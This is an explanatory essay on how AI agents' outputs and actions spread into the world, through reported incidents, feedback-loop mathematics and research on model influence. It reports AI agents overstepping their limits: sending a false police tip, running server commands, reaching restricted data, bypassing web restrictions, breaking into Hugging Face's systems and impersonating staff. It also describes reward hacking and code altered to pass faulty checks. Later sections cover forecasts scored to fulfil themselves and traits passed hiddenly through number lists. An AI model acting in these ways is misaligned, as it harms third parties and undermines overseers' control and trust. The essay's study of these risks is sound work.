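On 18 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the agent began the tip with "I may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

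Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the police, who later found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

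Sceptics can fairly count this as a case of an institution absorbing an error. A website that takes anonymous tips from the public has to cope with pranks and mistakes, and this one could do so before language models existed. But stopping the tip did not correct the agent. Nobody at the police department had any reason to look through the spam and report a problem to Anthropic, so the same kind of error could have continued elsewhere.

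Many copies can also overwhelm a filter that works well against one. If it stops 99% of false tips, a single false tip will probably do no harm, but if 10,000 copies each send one, about 100 will get through and detectives will have to spend time on them. The filter might do even worse if the tips that get past it share a feature that makes them convincing.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In others, Claude ran commands on a server, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic says that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It described the effects of the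 cases found so far as minimal, but this is its own judgement, and it withheld details at the request of the organisations involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Finding such incidents after the fact is hard because there are so many records to search. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It didn't find a fourth, from January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring up to a point, but a model reviewing another copy's transcript may overlook the kind of misstep it would make itself.

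### Why some effects were larger

The proof, the break-in and the false tip differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Navier–Stokes proof | Hugging Face break-in | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | About 10,000 | About 700 in the attack | One |
| What they could reach | Code tools and a saved copy of the internet | Outside servers, which OpenAI had not intended | Live websites |
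| Coordination | Shared results, with people directing the groups | Shared messages and assignments, with no person directing them | None |
| Speed | 88 hours | Under three days from first message to servers | A single submission |
| What stood in the way | A problem open for 90 years | A company's security | A public form, then a spam label |
| Effect | A major theorem | Access to a company's systems | Almost none |

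The number of copies doesn't fully explain their effects. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and most of them never joined the message board. Those that did had an effect because they pooled what they learned. Once one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others could use it, so the company's defences had to withstand the best attempt rather than the average one. The proof also needed only one success. But in Philadelphia, successfully submitting a form achieved nothing, because the form led only to another filter.

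The largest benefit, the proof, also needed the fewest permissions. The agents that produced it did not need to change anything outside their own computers, because a proof is a text that anybody can check. Much like an ordinary answer, it affects mathematics only if people read and accept it. The harmful effects all depended on access to real systems, so a company can prevent many of the harms by restricting that access and still get benefits of this kind. However, some useful agents, such as those that book travel or repair a live website, do need access to the outside world.

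The break-in was harder to stop because it grew from one agent's discovery to hundreds of participants within a day. Slow detection mattered more in Philadelphia, where detectives could have spent 81 days on a false lead before anyone told them where the tip came from, if it had been convincing.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had not run these tests, there would have been no break-in and no false tip. Using a rival's model in each test might have made much less difference. Models from both companies went beyond their tasks within the same few weeks, and in October agents in a third company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that the agents accessed no private data. The pattern looks more like a common weakness of current agents given too much access than a peculiarity of one model.

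## When a model's outputs return as inputs

A model's output can change the data that the same model, or a later one, uses. For example, a chatbot tells people what their used bicycles are worth, they set their prices accordingly, and the chatbot's next version learns from those prices. The formula for an effect counts each output once, so it leaves out what an output adds when it returns as an input.

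### The simplest feedback loop

Suppose the chatbot predicts a price of x pounds for a certain kind of bicycle, and such bicycles then sell for

price = a + bx

Here *a* is the part of the price that doesn't depend on the prediction, and *b* is how far the price moves when the prediction moves by a pound. The prediction x comes true if x = a + bx, which means x = a ÷ (1 − b). If *a* is £20 and *b* is 0.8, x is £100.

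Now suppose the chatbot always predicts £1 more than the latest price. It predicts £101, and bicycles sell for £100.80. The next version learns the new price, adds its usual pound and predicts £101.80. Each round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, so a lean of size d grows to

d + bd + b²d + ... = d ÷ (1 − b)

The prediction ends up at £105, so the lean has grown fivefold, and the price ends up at £104. If *b* were only 0.01 (and *a* were £99, to give the same starting price), the prediction would end up at about £101.01 and the price would rise by about a penny.

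A lean grows like this only if it recurs in every round. If the chatbot overestimates by £1 once and then learns prices correctly, the error shrinks to 80p, then 64p, and reaches 11p after ten rounds. But if *b* is above 1, even a single error keeps growing. If *b* is negative, people react against the prediction, and feedback makes a lean smaller.

So claiming that one model has little influence means claiming that *b* is close to zero. The value of *b* depends on how people deploy the model. If only 2% of sellers consult the chatbot and they move their prices halfway towards its answer, *b* is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. If every seller consulted it and followed it as closely as the Korean employees followed their pension advice, *b* would be about 0.37, and a lean would grow by a factor of 1.6. A value of 0.8 is more likely where software sets the price automatically.

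Rival models can multiply the effect of one model's lean, even if they have no lean of their own. Suppose five chatbots share the sellers equally, *b* is 0.8 for all five together, and only one of them predicts prices £1 too high. That chatbot directly raises the average price by 16p. But all five learn from the new prices and repeat the increase, so the price ends up 80p higher.

Even when feedback is strong, other factors can still shape a model's predictions. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the most promising ones more prominent placement. Even if placement accounts for 90% of the outcome and the video's quality for only 10%, repeated retraining eventually ranks the videos by quality, provided the feedback is equally strong for every video. If the feedback strength *b* is 0.5 for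 one video and 0.9 for another of the same quality, the second ends up with five times the predicted watch time of the first.

Measuring *b* is hard outside such examples because, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction*, the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In the bicycle market, the prediction rises by 80p in one round and 64p in the next, and dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.8. If cycling became fashionable in the same month, this calculation could not separate the effect of the fashion from the feedback.

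### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is *performative* if it changes its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one public prediction can still come true, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction.

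Simon's argument can be drawn as a square graph, with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the prediction.

In machine learning, a model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model, even if a different model would have led to a better result.

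The same event can also have several stable predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. Under the reaction curve the researchers chose, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the probability of a run that results from publishing them.

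If the newspaper publishes 50%, the true probability becomes 47.6%, and repeated updates would lower the prediction until it settled at 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, the true probability becomes 71.8%, and updates would raise the prediction to 90%. The bank will therefore probably survive if the newspaper starts at 59%, and probably fail if it starts at 61%. In the bicycle market, a small lean had a proportional effect, but near a tipping point like this one it can have a far larger effect. The curve is invented, though, and nobody knows how many real markets have such tipping points.

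### Could a model favour self-fulfilling answers?

A video platform can make its viewers easier to predict by steering them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry that an advanced predictive model might similarly give answers that make the world easier to predict. For example, if investors trade on the model's forecasts and it predicts that the stock market will fall, they sell, and the market falls.

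The bank example shows how this could happen. A common way to grade forecasts is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. If the newspaper's AI predicts a 10% or 90% chance of a run, either forecast is accurate once published, and its average score is 0.82. If it predicts a run with certainty, the true probability of a run becomes 94.6%, and its average score rises to 2 × 0.946 − 1, or 0.892. No other prediction scores higher. An AI that chose its answers to maximize its score would therefore cause the bank run and slightly overstate its probability.

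Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring prediction is generally not honest, and that the possible error grows with the prediction's influence. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Whether a real model would behave this way depends on its training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model learns from text written before it existed, so its own predictions have never affected its training data. Training therefore gives it no reason either to account for its influence or to ignore it. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that some procedures, including repeated retraining, lead to honest or nearly honest predictions because they never reward the model for influencing the outcome.

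Hubinger and colleagues argue that a self-fulfilling forecast could lead somewhere terrible even if people refused to act on forecasts that looked bad. It would only have to look good to the people reading it, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Even a forecast that looks bad can come true, since each investor who expects prices to fall is better off selling, which pushes prices down.

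As a proposed remedy, people would agree in advance to ignore the model's answer if a random draw comes out a certain way, then ask the model what would happen in that case. Its answer then couldn't directly influence the outcome. But other predictive models might still anticipate the answer and act on it, and Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this remedy. Their argument is entirely about what future models might do, and it includes no experiment in which a language model behaved this way.

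### An accurate model that harms patients

A medical example is clearer and doesn't require assuming that the model chooses its predictions strategically. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

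Suppose that at a hypothetical hospital, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months with radiotherapy. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the first group but falls to 20% in the second, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The model correctly predicts a worse outlook for the second group, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, and half of those who would have survived now die within six months.

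The gap between the two groups has widened from 20 percentage points to 40, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly. A hospital that checked only this gap would consider the model a success.

Comparing predicted and actual survival rates would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% and only 20% of patients survived. But if engineers then retrained the model on the new records, it would correctly predict 20%. The model would be performatively stable, but some patients would still die because they didn't get the radiotherapy they needed.

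This kind of loop does harm if doctors who used to treat everybody now withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and the treatment would have helped those patients. If the treatment also helps the other patients, or at least doesn't hurt them, the model will separate the two groups as well as before or better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that these conditions don't require extreme treatment effects.

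A useful model can look less accurate after deployment. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers them extra care. If the care works, many of the predictions turn out wrong. But a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Accuracy after deployment therefore cannot show whether a model helps or harms. To find out, a hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors saw the forecasts with patients whose doctors did not, as the researchers in Sichuan did with chatbot advice.

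These are ordinary statistical models, and the radiotherapy case is a thought experiment. A language model that summarises a patient's outlook could start the same loop if doctors act on the summary.

### Loops within one deployment

Feedback through retraining can take months per round, but a model can also read the results of its own earlier outputs within minutes. Suppose a model repeatedly rewrites a shop's advertisement after reading how many people clicked on the previous version. Clicks rise every time, but by the twentieth version, the advertisement promises a discount that the shop doesn't offer.

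In 2024, Pan and colleagues studied loops like this and used the term *in-context reward hacking* for cases where the model gets better at raising a score but worse at doing what people wanted. The model's weights never change, and all the adjustment comes from the text it reads as it works. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern when one model repeatedly revises its work and another grades it. The grades can keep rising while the true quality of the work falls.

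Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) tests models on programming tasks in which some of the automatic checks are wrong, so a model can be told that its correct program failed. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to satisfy the faulty checks. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced some of this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Checks can make long pipelines more reliable, but a bad check can turn a correct program into a faulty one, which the pipeline then records as a success.

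An independent measurement can reveal the gap between the score and the real result. *OPERA* (2026), a system in which language models run optical experiments, withholds a reference measurement from the models so that researchers can count how often the score improved while the physical apparatus did not.

A company that runs a chatbot can make a similar comparison between versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a social chatbot that its developers repeatedly retrained on user feedback, using a second model to predict which replies users would prefer. In more than 70% of cases, the second model predicted that users would prefer version 12's replies, but real users engaged with that version less than before. The developers discovered this by testing each version on live users. Engagement grew over the whole project, though not entirely because of the new versions, and higher engagement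 doesn't mean users were better off.

If *b* is 0.8, a lean reaches 89% of its final size after ten rounds of a loop. An agent might complete ten rounds in an afternoon, but ten generations of models could take several years. Ending the session usually ends the fast loop, though, unless the agent has saved its conclusions or already acted on them.

### How much of the web do models write?

Model outputs also reach later models through the web, where developers collect much of their training text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the web's text AI has written. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran two AI detectors on the English pages and one on the rest. They then corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors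 flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The increase was uneven. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on American government and university sites. It was lower on the most widely linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked ones (27.5%), which include small-business sites and personal pages. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore collect a smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

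Hardt provides a way to calculate how much of a model's quirks would survive this route. Suppose a share λ (lambda) of each new model's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is a fixed body of human writing. A quirk of the first model is then multiplied by λ in every generation. If λ were 24%, 24% of the quirk would remain after one generation, 6% after two and just over 1% after three. If something else in the company's training added the same quirk each time, the quirk would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 times its original size.

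Even this estimate probably overstates one model's influence, because many models wrote those pages and people wrote part of the text on the edited ones. If one model wrote a tenth of the AI text, only about 2.4% of its quirk would survive a single generation. But the calculation assumes that human writing doesn't change. If people pick up phrases and opinions from chatbots, some of the model's influence will return in text that no detector flags.

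Developers can also deliberately train a model on AI text, which can then make up a much larger share of the training data. At 90%, a recurring lean would grow tenfold, and a one-off quirk would take about seven generations to halve. Some researchers fear *model collapse*, in which models degrade because they learn mostly from one another. Hardt's results suggest that a steady supply of human text prevents this, although they assume perfect training on unlimited data.

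With limited data, random errors can also carry over. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study systems that help to produce their own training data. A chance error in one round changes the data for the next, so it affects later versions. In their experiments, one of which used language models, standard confidence intervals far too often excluded the value the system was approaching. A company that tests only the latest round could therefore be too sure of where repeated training will lead.

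### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering a model's text before training another model on it may not keep the first model's unwanted traits out of the second. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

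Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among others, but not between models that had started training from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this limit with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained teachers to prefer a certain animal, removed any explicit mention of it from the teachers' number lists, and trained students on what was left. Control students learned from numbers that an unbiased model had produced. The researchers then counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than any of the controls:

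| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

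So a trait can pass between unrelated models, but usually far more weakly than between related ones. The last column overstates the effect in the weak cases, because it leaves out the runs in which the student didn't beat every control.

The numbers were more closely related to the trait than they looked. Tang and colleagues made new lists in which each number appeared as often as it did in the teacher's lists, but in random order. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The biased teacher evidently chose some numbers more often than others, which a filter looking for animal names would not detect.

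Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the weak transfers in the table. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a Pythia model after training all the weights.

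A test for the original trait might miss some of what a student has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire related traits. In one experiment with 30 favourite colours, a teacher's preference for one colour could also make the student more likely to name another.

A preference for bears is very different from a harmful trait in a commercial model. Most of these tests used Pythia models with only 160 million parameters, and the longer training that strengthened the preference also made some students worse at ordinary language. The pattern still matters for replaceability, because a company that trains its next model on the outputs of a closely related one could pass on a trait that would barely transfer to a rival's model. This influence therefore mostly stays within one family of models.

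### Models that help build their successors

Models also write code and run experiments for the companies that develop the next generation of models. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

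Claude's research judgement has improved too, by Anthropic's own measure. The company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But a person is more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the figures may not apply to research decisions in general.

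Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November.

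These statements may both be true, since Kavukcuoglu was speaking weeks later and AI could be helping a great deal while other parts of the work get harder. But the October report is better evidence about the rate of progress up to October, because it was based on an internal index of capabilities, while the interview gave a general judgement.

AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up development much. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and the rest goes on running experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what to try. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 70% as long, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The 26% figure covers more than code, but it depends on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and AI can lead a piece of work without making it finish sooner.

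Outsiders have little chance to check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

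None of the figures isolates the effect of one model either. Claude is a series of models, and several versions may have contributed to the same project. If one version had been unavailable, Anthropic's engineers could have used the previous one. The counterfactual effect of the newest version is therefore only the progress it adds over the previous version. A company could measure this by randomly assigning research tasks to the new model or the old one.

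The bicycle formula shows why that difference would matter. Suppose a model saves its developers one month on the next model, and each month saved on one model saves *b* months on the one after it. If *b* is 0.2, the total saving is 1.25 months, and if it is 0.8, the total is five months. If *b* stays at 1 or more, the savings don't shrink from one model to the next until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits them. The published shares of code and research aren't enough to calculate *b*.

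Flaws could carry over in the same way. The Decoder describes Anthropic's concern that if AI systems fully took over the development of their successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". That would require each generation to pass on more of a flaw than it received. The number-list experiments by Tang and colleagues show one way a trait could reach a successor, but they follow it only from one teacher to one student, so they can't show whether it would grow or fade over several generations.
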